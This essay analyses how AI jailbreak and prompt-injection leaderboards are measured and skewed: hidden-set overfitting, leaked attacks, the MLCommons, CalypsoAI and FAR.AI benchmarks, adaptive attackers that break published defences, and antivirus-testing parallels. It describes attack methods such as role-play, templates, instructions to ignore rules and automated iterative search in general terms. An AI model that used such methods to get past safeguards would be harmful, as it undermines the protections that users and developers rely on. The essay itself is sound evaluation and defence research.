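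Adding scenarios reduces the standard error much more than adding attacks does. With a correlation of 0.2, doubling the attacks to 2,260 in the same 28 scenarios would only reduce it from 1.24 to 1.21 points. Spreading the original 1,130 attacks over 56 scenarios would reduce it to 0.92 points.

Many published differences are small enough for this to matter. On the tracker's benchmark for chemical misuse, Gray Swan reports success rates of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. An evaluator would need about 3,500 independent attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

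### How repeated scoring wears out a hidden set

A developer can overfit to attacks it has never read if it sees enough scores. Suppose it tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true attack success rate of 2%, on the same 1,130 hidden attacks and releases the version with the lowest measured rate. If chance affects each version's score independently, the released version will score about 1.3% on average, though new attacks will still work on it 2% of the time.

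*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that a competitor who uses each score to revise a model makes the model depend on the hidden data. The score can then keep improving while the model gets no better.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed this with random data in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 hidden ones. Each record had 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin toss, so no model could be expected to predict the labels of new records more than half the time. The analyst kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into one model. The model was more than 63% accurate on the hidden records but no better than chance on new ones.

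Their remedy is the reusable holdout, set out in full in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). One version, Thresholdout, limits what an analyst learns from each test:

1. A program compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the hidden data.
2. If the scores are close, the analyst receives only the training score and learns almost nothing about the hidden data.
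3. If they are far apart, the analyst receives the hidden score with some random noise added, and the program deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the analyst gets no more answers.

The number of tests this allows can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result.

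In a safety ranking, the delivered attacks would serve as the training data and the withheld ones as the hidden data. Precise results require many hidden attacks. Ignoring a constant factor, the guarantee needs at least ln(m/β)/τ² of them, where m is the number of tests, τ the largest acceptable error and β the chance of exceeding it. For 100 tests, an error of one percentage point and a 5% chance of exceeding it, that is about 76,000 attacks, while commercial sets usually have a few thousand. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the guarantee covers the worst case and success rates near zero vary less than it assumes. Dwork and colleagues also used looser settings in their experiment than their proof requires, and the method still worked.

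Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a simpler method for public rankings, which requires the evaluator to report accurately only the best result so far. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as one percentage point. A developer gets a new score, rounded to the nearest step, only if its model beats the previous best by more than one step. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old score.

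| Version | Measured attack success rate | Score the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 5% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 4% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 4% |

The developer can't tell whether version 3 was better than version 2, so it can't build on small differences that may be due to luck. Since the score can't fall below zero, a developer that starts at 5% can receive at most four new scores, however many versions it submits.

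Blum and Hardt prove that, with n hidden items and k submissions, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

An ordinary ranking can have an error on the order of √(k/n) after k submissions are scored on n hidden items. With 4,000 hidden items, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 makes that error ten times larger but raises the upper bound on the Ladder's error by only about 13%.

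Blum and Hardt use a deliberate attack on a ranking to show how repeated submissions can inflate a score, which also happens in ordinary use. A competitor submits random guesses at the hidden answers, keeps the sets of guesses that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 yes-or-no answers, about 500 random submissions would make guessing look roughly 58% accurate. In Blum and Hardt's simulations, the score from their Ladder scoring method stayed within the error expected from chance.

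Honest competitors may cause much less damage. Blum and Hardt reanalysed 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams in a real contest to predict the quality of photographs. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary method. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they also found that only two of the next nine submissions differed significantly from the top one.

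The Ladder needs a large test, and halving the limit on its error takes roughly eight times as many items. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a randomised version that needs about 5.7 times as many for the same improvement. The original Ladder is also easier to exploit with several accounts because, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that enters a dozen separately named models in a safety ranking has a similar advantage.

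A more serious problem with using the Ladder for published safety scores is that a developer would keep its old score even if its new model were less safe. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, justifies the method by assuming that researchers care only whether a model beats the previous best, but customers also need to know when a model is less safe than the one before it. The method is better suited to private feedback during development. The evaluator could then measure the finished model on attacks that had never been used to give that developer feedback.

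### Leaks that secrecy doesn't stop

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send its attacks through the developer's servers. The developer could store them and train on them later, perhaps without knowing they came from a test, since it has good reason to study any prompt that looks like an attack. A test set may therefore be new to the developer only the first time it is used.

An evaluator can ask for no-retention terms, under which the developer agrees to delete the prompts after the test. These terms would probably stop a careful company from using the prompts by accident. But the evaluator can't verify that the developer deleted every copy, and the developer may be reluctant to exempt anyone from the monitoring it uses to catch criminals.

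An evaluator can also publish only the first result for each model. The developer then can't test 20 versions and cite the best, or patch the model against the attacks and ask for another test. The evaluator needs to set out in advance when a technical failure justifies a rerun, or a developer could call any bad result a technical failure. Testing one model may also leak the attacks to its developer before the next model's first run. A strict evaluator would therefore use each attack only once per developer, which quickly becomes expensive.

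Keeping a test set private also doesn't help much if the same people write attacks for the ranking and for developers, which is a risk with Gray Swan's small group of leading contestants.

The evaluator could recruit attackers who have never contributed to a developer's data. However, these recruits may know the same published techniques, and few people can now break the strongest models. If the recruits are less skilled, every model will look safer than it is. The evaluator can check their skill by having them attack an older model with known weaknesses.

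Test scenarios can be public even when the attack texts aren't. Dziemian and colleagues published the software for all 41 of their competition scenarios, without most of the attacks, so that researchers could try their own. A developer can use such software with an automated attacker to practise on the exact tasks in the benchmark. That is useful security work, but the benchmark then no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar scenarios. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing one group of scenarios for research and using another for the ranking.

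The people who build a test also know its contents. Employees of Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft helped build the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, and two of the eight models it tested came from Google. Nothing suggests that anyone passed on the attacks, but a list of who had access to them would help readers judge the risk of a leak.

Developers could reduce the uncertainty by stating whether they had trained on a vendor's attacks, other work by its contributors or its published scenarios. Readers would then know which kind of unseen test the score represents. But a developer's staff may not know the origin of every training example, and outsiders would find it hard to prove a statement false.

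A small reserve could expose some leaks. The evaluator would randomly set aside a few hundred attacks, avoid sending them to any closed model for a year, then run them once alongside the regular set. If 1% of the regular attacks worked but 8% of the reserved ones did, the regular set had probably leaked. Epoch AI planned a similar reserve for FrontierMath. A reserve can't show whether a developer has studied the contributors or scenarios behind both sets, because that would improve the developer's results on both.

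### How MLCommons hides its tests

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI benchmarks, publishes about half of its AILuminate safety benchmark as a practice set and keeps the rest as a held-out set for official tests. The full benchmark has more than 24,000 plain prompts in each language, with no jailbreaks. Developers get no advance access to the held-out prompts or to the model that judges the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025).

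MLCommons then released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025, and reports that all 39 models did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test. It removed the models' names and warned that the judging error rates were too high to base important decisions on the results.

Version 1.0 followed in October 2026, with named models. Maple and colleagues started from 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 subject areas, taken from the public practice set, not the secret official one. To select them, they ran the practice prompts on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. Within each subject, they ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had answered safely and kept the top 75. Two people then chose 24 from each subject that were clear, short and easy to rework as jailbreaks.

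This procedure favours requests that most models refuse but some answer, which leaves room for a jailbreak to make a difference. The success rates therefore aren't representative of harmful requests in general.

The team reworked the requests using 12 known jailbreak techniques. They tested each technique on about 15 other prompts and three models, and kept the settings that worked best. They later dropped one technique from the results because the automated judge couldn't handle it properly.

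Only the reworked prompts are secret. A developer can download the practice set, apply published techniques to it and produce attacks that closely resemble the hidden ones. Version 1.0 is therefore a private test set built from existing requests and techniques. The team plans to use the secret official prompts in a later version, which would partly fix this weakness.

MLCommons tested only open-weight models, partly so that it could control who kept the prompts. This avoids sending the attacks to the companies being ranked, but it excludes most of the models at the top of other safety rankings. MLCommons chose the models by number of downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. Ten qualified, but two dropped out when the hosting service changed its catalogue.

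### What the MLCommons results show

MLCommons defines the resilience gap as the increase in the rate of unsafe answers when models face jailbreaks instead of plain requests. Here the rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The gap averaged about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models. Among the five larger ones, it was 3.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and negative for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

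The gap also varied by subject.

| Subject | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Weapons of mass harm | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 points |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

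The jailbreaks had the largest effect on subjects where models were most likely to refuse a plain request. But some of the plain-request figures are based on very few unsafe answers. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models.

The kind of jailbreak mattered too. Role-play and ready-made templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that asked for the answer in a set format 32.8%. Encoding a request, making small changes to its wording or directly telling the model to ignore its rules worked 12% to 15% of the time. The models may have refused the encoded requests or failed to understand them.

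The largest uncertainty is the accuracy of the automated judges. Maple and colleagues report that the judges missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The 37.9% rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because judges with that error rate would have flagged 37.9% of answers even if every answer were safe, and they flagged only 18.65% of the answers to jailbreaks.

The error rates come from 859 human-labelled answers produced from 15 requests. Those answers may have been harder to judge than the benchmark's, many of which were probably plain refusals. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on which were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88, but a single person labelled the rest. The true share of unsafe answers could therefore be well above or below 18.65%.

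MLCommons partly allows for this by publishing broad grades instead of exact ranks. A model gets "Good" if its rate of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference model. If the judge makes the same proportion of errors for every model, the grades are more reliable than the percentages. But the judge may make more mistakes with some models' style of answer, which could change their grades.

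### What outsiders can no longer check

Maple and colleagues published the 37.9% figure, so readers can spot the problem with it, but they can't find the cause because the answers, the labels and the judge's instructions are all secret. With a public test, anyone could read a few hundred answers and count the mistakes.

Secrecy can also hide unfair attacks. After running the tests, the team found that one jailbreak technique had used a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models they ranked, to write its prompts. They had also used it to choose the attack settings. Both uses could make the jailbreaks work better on Qwen than on the other models. The team disclosed the overlap and calculated that removing the technique wouldn't change Qwen's grade, but that calculation doesn't cover the choice of settings for the other techniques. Without that disclosure, an outsider would have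 had little chance of discovering the overlap.

The test items may be poor. If the evaluator mislabels a harmless question as an attack, a model that sensibly answers it looks unsafe. Readers could raise that objection to Young's new prompts because he printed an example. A company that ranks badly in a private test can't easily tell whether its model is weak or the test is wrong.

MLCommons shares its evidence only with approved auditors and researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed how the team carried out the attacks. The review would reassure readers more if they knew which organisation did it and whether it builds any of the ranked models.

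Vendors could let outsiders check much more without releasing the attacks. They could publish the number of successes in each scenario, so that readers could calculate the sampling error. An auditor chosen by someone other than the vendor could re-judge a random sample of answers. If the auditor disagreed with the vendor's judge on 20% of 400 answers, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between 16% and 24%. The auditor could also compare the attack texts with what the vendor had delivered to each developer, and publish the share that were close copies. Readers could then estimate each developer's exposure to the test, which they can't do from the vendor's promise of secrecy.

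## Renewed attack sets and attackers that adapt

An evaluator can replace its attacks regularly instead of protecting one set for years, so that what developers learned from old attacks matters less. It can also bring in an attacker who writes new attacks for each model.

### Replacing the attacks

CalypsoAI, the company behind F5's rankings, updated its attacks every month. In August 2025, AI agents carried out the whole update for the first time. According to CalypsoAI's *Model Security Leaderboards* (2025), the agents reviewed more than 3,000 publications, identified 300 possible new kinds of attack and proposed 20 to the company's researchers. The agents then wrote 10,000 prompts, revising them to find what worked on different models. The average CASI score fell by 12.5%.

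Developers may have trained their models on the earlier attacks, which would have made the earlier scores too high. The new attacks were probably also harder, given how the agents refined them. But the average may have fallen partly because CalypsoAI added low-scoring models that month. Grok 4 scored 3.32, Kimi K2 32.06 and Solar Pro 2 51.34, and three models from Mistral averaged 13.36. If the company had previously tested 20 models with an average of 55, adding those six would have cut the average by 14%, to about 47, without any change in the attacks.

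In its notes, CalypsoAI doesn't report how many models it averaged or whether they included the new ones. The company knew a new model could have this effect, because it wrote in July that the release of Claude 4 Sonnet had skewed the previous month's scores. Qwen3-235B, already in the ranking, lost 5 points (about 9%) in August, but Alibaba had updated the model in the meantime.

The July notes contain better evidence of overfitting. An attack that Microsoft had described publicly in early 2024 was becoming less effective, while two attacks developed at CalypsoAI still worked well. CalypsoAI suggested that developers were "teaching to the test". If models had become more robust in general, its own attacks should have lost some of their effect too. However, CalypsoAI had introduced those attacks only in May and published no success rates for them. It also sells testing, so it gains if customers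 believe that public attacks are no longer enough.

### Linking an old test to a new one

An evaluator can distinguish overfitting from harder attacks by keeping some old attacks in the new test and running both old and new attacks on the same models, including one finished before any of the attacks were written. The figures in this invented example are attack success rates.

| Model | Attacks kept from the old test | New attacks |
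|---|---|---|
| Old model, finished before anyone wrote the attacks | 30% | 40% |
| Current model | 5% | 20% |

The old model can't have trained on either the old or the new attacks, so its results suggest that the new ones are about a third more effective. About 7% of the new attacks should therefore work on the current model, but 20% do. The extra 13 points probably arise because the current model was trained on the old attacks or similar ones. The evaluator should choose an old model that nobody used to develop the attacks, because attacks written to beat it would work unusually well on it.

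Shared attacks also let evaluators compare models tested at different times, much as exam boards repeat some questions to compare candidates from different years. For example, an evaluator might test model A in March and model B in June, with 1,000 attacks appearing in both tests.

| Model and date | Whole test | The 1,000 shared attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A, March | 18% | 15% |
| B, June | 20% | 10% |

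B looks less safe on the whole test but does better on the shared attacks. These succeed against B two-thirds as often as against A, so in March B would probably have scored about two-thirds of 18%, or 12%. This assumes that B's advantage extends to the rest of the March test. A reliable estimate also requires many shared attacks. With only 200, there would be 30 successes against A and 20 against B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

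The shared attacks also become exposed, because the developer of a closed model receives them with every test. If B's developer trained on them and halved their success rate to 5%, B's estimated score for March would fall from 12% to 6%. Exposure to the shared attacks alone would distort the comparison between the full tests.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by replacing the shared attacks gradually, so that each test has some attacks in common with the one before. But errors accumulate across tests, so if each link between two tests has a standard error of one point, a chain of twelve links has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The evaluator can also look for exposure by comparing shared attacks of different ages. If a model resists attacks used in five earlier tests much better than equally hard attacks used in only one, its developer has probably seen the older ones.

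Retesting old models is another way to compare attack sets. Three GPT-5 models appear in both CalypsoAI's September 2025 notes and the November notes from F5 Labs (2025), which had added a new kind of jailbreak. The main model fell from 82.34 to 80.31 and the smallest from 86.44 to 85.55, while the middle one rose from 84.14 to 84.53. Scores fell by an average of only 0.8 points, so the November test was probably not much harder for these models, provided OpenAI hadn't changed them.

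### Defences that fell to adaptive attackers

A renewed static test still uses the same attacks on every model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' creators had reported success rates near zero.

In each round, the automated attackers proposed changes to an attack, scored the target's response, kept the most promising versions and used them to plan the next round. In one method, the attacking language model was also trained further using its scores. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

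One defence was a model trained on examples of prompt injection. Fixed attacks from a public test succeeded against it 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks raised the success rate to 96%. The success rate rose from as little as 1% to above 95% against two defences that used instructions to keep the model focused on the user's task. Three of four filters let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

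He, Wang and colleagues suggest that defences based on training fail because developers build the training examples from a handful of handwritten templates. The model learns to spot familiar patterns instead of learning to determine whether an instruction is relevant to the user's task.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and used different tests for different defences, so they warn against using the results to compare defences. The results do show that a defence with a near-zero score on a static test can still be easy to break.

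Some commercial models have since become much harder to break, even for attackers that adapt. Anthropic gave Gray Swan's automated attacker 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.8 failed at least once in 23 scenarios, Opus 5 in 13 and Sonnet 5 in 7. Until recently, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

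An assistant that has resisted many attackers may still fail against a better one. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. He thinks training has made such attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't rely on that training where an attack could do irreversible damage.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In the earlier comparison of Claude models, Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on Gray Swan's fixed benchmark but far worse in Anthropic's browser test. An adaptive test seems to have reversed their order, but the Claude Opus 5 system card also includes results for coding and for operating a screen. The figures below are for models with reasoning on and no added safeguards.

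| Test | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 tries | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Coding, success per try | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| Operating a screen, success per try | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Browser, success per try | 0.93% | 29.7% |
| Browser, environments broken within 10 tries | 9 of 129 | 71 of 129 |

Mythos 5's lead on the Gray Swan benchmark may be due to chance. With only 28 scenarios, the standard error of the 3.3-point difference could be as high as 5.4 points. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports 2.8% for Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so small differences can appear without a change of model. The browser difference, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

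Adaptation alone doesn't explain the reversal, because the two models were close in the coding and screen tests, which also used an adaptive attacker. Sonnet 5 also tied with Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's live contest, although attacks on Opus 4.8 worked 31.5% of the time in the browser test. The contest covered coding, tool use and operating a screen, but had no separate browser category. The weakness therefore seems specific to browsing or to the attacks in the browser test.

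It is also unclear how far the browser attacks adapted to each model. VentureBeat (2026) describes an attacker that adapted in real time, and Anthropic includes the test among those in which attackers refine their attacks. But Anthropic says it replaces the attack sets when models saturate them, which suggests that red teamers wrote at least some attacks in advance. If they developed those attacks on models such as Opus 4.8, the test would be biased against those models and would favor Sonnet 5, which came out later.

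Anthropic knew about the browser weakness before it released Sonnet 5. It could have trained the new model on other browser attacks without using the test's own environments. Such training would explain the result and be useful to customers. The figures for both models exactly match those in each model's system card, so Anthropic probably reused them instead of running the two models side by side.

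In June, Anthropic also compared Mythos 5 with its predecessor, Mythos Preview. On the old Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attack success within 100 tries fell from 6.1% for Mythos Preview to 4.8% for Mythos 5. But success per try rose from zero to 0.45% in coding, from 0.43% to 0.82% when operating a screen, and from 5.9% to 29.7% in the browser. The improvement on the old benchmark may mean little, because an earlier result for Mythos Preview was also 4.8%. The rise in the browser is much harder to dismiss, and it did not show up on the old benchmark.

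### Ranking by the cost of a break

A fixed number of tries counts cheap and expensive attacks equally. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard instead ranks models by the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the method:

1. They assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They avoided exact copies because developers patch widely circulated attacks.
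2. They combined the techniques at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. An experienced red teamer put together another 500.
3. They tried each candidate on eight harmful requests in each of five subject areas. Candidates that worked on at least half the requests in an area went on to 24 more, and those that passed again faced the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

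The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average cost per jailbreak was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither the random search nor the expert found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A second calculation estimates what an attacker would spend to find just one:

cost = price per try × tries per candidate × candidates needed × adjustment for near-duplicates

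The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, and tries it on the remaining 95 of the 103 only if at least half of the eight work. Suppose a try costs 10 cents, 5% of candidates get past the first eight requests, and one candidate in 50 is universal. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95, or 12.75, tries per candidate and needs 50 candidates, which costs about $64. If many of the successful candidates are variations on one trick, adjusting for this raises the cost, because the attacker has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

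With this calculation, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the subject. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI's claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore depends on the simpler calculation. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini under both calculations, but the subject that looks weakest changes. Hacking is Grok's cheapest subject in the simpler calculation, at $24, but the most expensive of the four in the second, at $206.

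The figure of about $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, if one exists. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, up to about 0.3% of all candidates could still work, at 95% confidence. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist.

The limit is the same for every model and subject where the search found nothing, even though the formula depends on the price of each model's answers. It is probably a common cap, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is safer.

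### What can distort the cost

The estimate depends on the developer's prices, so halving them halves the estimated cost of a jailbreak, even though the model is no easier to break. A model that writes longer answers costs more per try and so looks safer. The estimate also leaves out the attacker's working time and the cost of building FAR.AI's tools.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures attacks by the number of computing operations they need, so price changes don't affect the measure. Within a single model, that number varied up to about fivefold between kinds of harm. Computation-heavy attacks needed many more operations against larger models, but larger models offered little extra protection against templates that take little computation. The mix of attacks can therefore affect a ranking based on computing operations too.

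Errors by FAR.AI's automated judges can make a model look more expensive to break than it is. In a check against human labels, the judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would need to work about 98% of the time to reach a measured success rate of 75%. In biology, the judges missed a third of successes, so a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average.

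The search found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini, which may be partly because the judges missed some successes. The judges probably miss fewer when a jailbreak produces full answers, since they confirmed ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the results of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. People checked 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks.

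FAR.AI's ranking also leaves out attackers that adapt to the model, because of their cost. Timm and colleagues say these attackers can be especially effective against the most robust models. A low-cost adaptive attack on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore not contradict FAR.AI's result.

### The attacker as a source of error

The result of a test with an adaptive attacker depends on the attacker as well as the model. In FAR.AI's test, 6.3% of the random candidates were universal for Grok 4.5 and 1.8% for Gemini. Among the expert's candidates, the shares were 77% and 46%. The expert's candidates made both models look far weaker and reduced the ratio between their shares from 3.5 to 1.7. All 500 expert candidates came from one person, so another expert might have produced a different ratio.

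Automated attackers vary just as much. In July, Gray Swan's attacker succeeded on 0.31% of tries against Sonnet 5 across 40 coding scenarios. The stronger attacker in Anthropic's later tests, also across 40 coding scenarios, succeeded on 19.47%, more than 60 times as often. Scores from the two attackers can't sensibly appear in the same table.

People may still find attacks that automated methods miss. In selected tests by Nasr and colleagues, the human contestants together broke every scenario, while the automated search broke 69%. But many people were attacking at once, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical contestant was better than the software.

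Luck matters most when an evaluator reports only whether a model broke within a fixed budget. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of breaking model A in a week and a 40% chance of breaking model B. With one independent attempt on each, the safer model, B, ranks higher only 36% of the time. The models tie 48% of the time, and A ranks higher 16% of the time. An evaluator needs many attackers or many separate scenarios to rank the models reliably.

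An adaptive attacker can also have an advantage against models it has practised on. Anthropic warns that its coding results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 aren't directly comparable with the others because Gray Swan trained the attacker on that model, then transferred the attacker to newer ones. A fairer test would give the attacker the same practice time and number of tries on every model.

Developers currently use different attackers and tests. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. That score and Anthropic's 31.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser don't show which model is safer. A shared ranking would need to state the attacker's version, training, budget and knowledge of each model's defences.

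### Training against a known attacker

A developer can train against an automated attacker if it has access to the attacker or can build a similar one, as OpenAI did for its Atlas browser. Anthropic says it keeps its browser environments out of training, but it does not say the same about the 40 coding scenarios it uses with Gray Swan's attacker.

Training against an attacker that keeps changing should teach a model more than training on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image recognition, where the only training that made models meaningfully robust generated new attacks as it ran. Even that training protected models only against the kinds of attack it used. They advise developers not to treat the paper's automated attacks as a target, because a model that withstands them could still fall to another method.

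An evaluator can measure how much training against a familiar attacker has lowered that attacker's success rate by adding a second attacker that the developer has never used. Suppose the familiar attacker succeeds on 0.5% of tries and the unfamiliar one on 6%. If both succeeded equally often against an older model that was trained against neither, most of the difference probably comes from training against the familiar one. The second attacker must use different methods, because a new copy of the same software would probably look for the same weaknesses.

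FAR.AI will face this problem when it updates its leaderboard. It gave frontier developers an unredacted report before publication so that they could improve their safeguards. The developers can train against the 67 techniques behind the attacks, even though they can't memorise all 100 million combinations. That would make their models safer against those techniques, and FAR.AI would then need new ones to measure how far the protection extends beyond them.

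## What antivirus testing shows about the same problem

Companies that test antivirus software have faced a similar problem for decades. They run each product on samples of malware and rank it by the share it detects. Malware is software written to do harm, such as viruses and programs that steal passwords. But antivirus makers collect samples too, and they have exchanged them for years, according to AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization.

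### The WildList and the VB100 award

In 1993, Joe Wells created the WildList, a list of viruses that were actually spreading. A virus qualified if at least two members of a group of antivirus researchers reported it from more than one site, according to Zwienenberg et al. (2013). Virus Bulletin, a British testing body, introduced its VB100 award in 1998 and used the WildList to determine which viruses counted as in circulation. To win, a product had to detect all of them without mistaking any harmless file for malware, as the antivirus company ESET (2010) explained when it won its 60th award.

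Most of the people who reported viruses to the list worked for antivirus companies. A company that received all the samples had an exposure of 100%, so VB100 measured how well its product detected malware it already had.

Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!*, set out the main criticisms of the list. They worked at AV-TEST, a German lab that runs its own tests. They found that the list gained an average of 13 samples a month, while AV-TEST received about 225,000 new malware files a month. Many of those files were variants of the same malware, but the list also left out whole categories because it covered only malware that copies itself, such as viruses and worms. By one company's count, Trojan horses, which don't copy themselves, made up 83% of new malware in early 2007.

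The list was also out of date. It usually appeared at least 40 days after the month it covered, and many tests used a three-month-old edition to give companies time to add the samples to their products. The equivalent in an AI ranking would be a tester who waits for every developer to patch the attacks before running them.

Marx and Dessmann also objected that antivirus companies reported the samples, helped pay for the list and then paid for tests based on it. The list's owner sold certifications, so it would profit if products passed easily. Marx and Dessmann suggested that companies might avoid reporting malware their own products missed, but called this speculation.

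AV-Comparatives, an Austrian lab, wrote that most of the vendors' technical staff at a 2007 workshop admitted liking the WildList because it was easy to pass and good for marketing. Products still failed sometimes because of false alarms, bugs or ten-year-old viruses on the list, and probably because some companies didn't receive the samples. But ESET reports an unbroken run of passes from 2002 to 2020, after which it left the test. Because a company can win the award for 18 years running, winning it is weak evidence that a product is getting better.

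Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* calls the VB100 award a minimum standard and warns that the test is unsuitable for comparing products or judging their full real-world protection. This is a later version of the rules, which lets a product miss up to 0.5% of samples. A pass did show that a product caught confirmed, circulating viruses with few false alarms. This was useful because infected computers kept sending out some viruses for years.

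### Testing a frozen product on later malware

In a retrospective test, the tester stops a product's updates on a set date and then tries the product on malware that appeared afterwards. The maker can't have included those samples in the updates the product received.

In February 2010, AV-Comparatives ran both kinds of test on the same 20 products. *File Detection Test February 2010* (2010) used about 1.22 million samples, mostly from the previous eight months. *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) used 27,271 samples that appeared between February 11 and 18, after the freeze. The median detection rate was 97.5% in the first test and 50% in the second.

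Products could use the internet in the first test but not in the second. Many products use it to look up suspicious files on their makers' servers. AV-Comparatives also reported how many known samples three products detected offline, which gives a rough idea of how much the lost connection mattered.

| Product | Known samples, online | Known samples, offline | New samples, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
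| Panda | 99.2% | 73.3% | 63% |
| McAfee | 98.9% | 94.9% | 38% |
| Trend Micro | 90.7% | 68.5% | 26% |
| PC Tools | 98.7% | not reported | 17% |
| Microsoft | 96.3% | not reported | 59% |
| Median of all 20 | 97.5% | not reported | 50% |

Panda's rate fell by 36 points, about 26 of them from losing the connection, leaving about 10 for the newness of the malware. McAfee's fell by 61 points, only 4 of them from losing the connection. A reader who compared only the first and last columns would badly overestimate Panda's generalisation gap.

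The test on known malware still gave some information about the order on new malware. The rank correlation between the two tests is about 0.6, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. The four best products on known malware were all among the best six on new malware. But PC Tools fell from sixth place to nineteenth, while Microsoft rose from fifteenth to joint fourth. A buyer worried about new malware could have made a serious mistake by using the known-malware ranking to choose between those two.

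AV-Comparatives only scanned the files, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that half of new malware would have infected users. Some products might have stopped more of the malware once it started to run, and users also received updates daily or even hourly.

AV-Comparatives also found from the industry's shared data that some companies had seen certain malware files months or even years before others. It tried to leave out any file seen before the freeze.

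Retrospective tests have become harder to run. Virus Bulletin dropped its version as obsolete, and AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) notes that many products now depend on online services. Disconnecting such a product removes part of its protection, but leaving it connected lets the maker keep updating the part on its servers. Closed AI models present the same difficulty because they run entirely on the developer's servers.

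### The Qihoo 360 case

On April 30, 2015, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin withdrew all the awards they had given the Chinese company Qihoo 360 that year. Its product contained several detection engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. Every version that Qihoo submitted for testing had Bitdefender's engine turned on and Qihoo's own turned off. As far as the labs could tell, the versions for its main markets had Qihoo's engine on and Bitdefender's off. The labs said in a joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, that the users' version would give considerably less protection and probably more false alarms.

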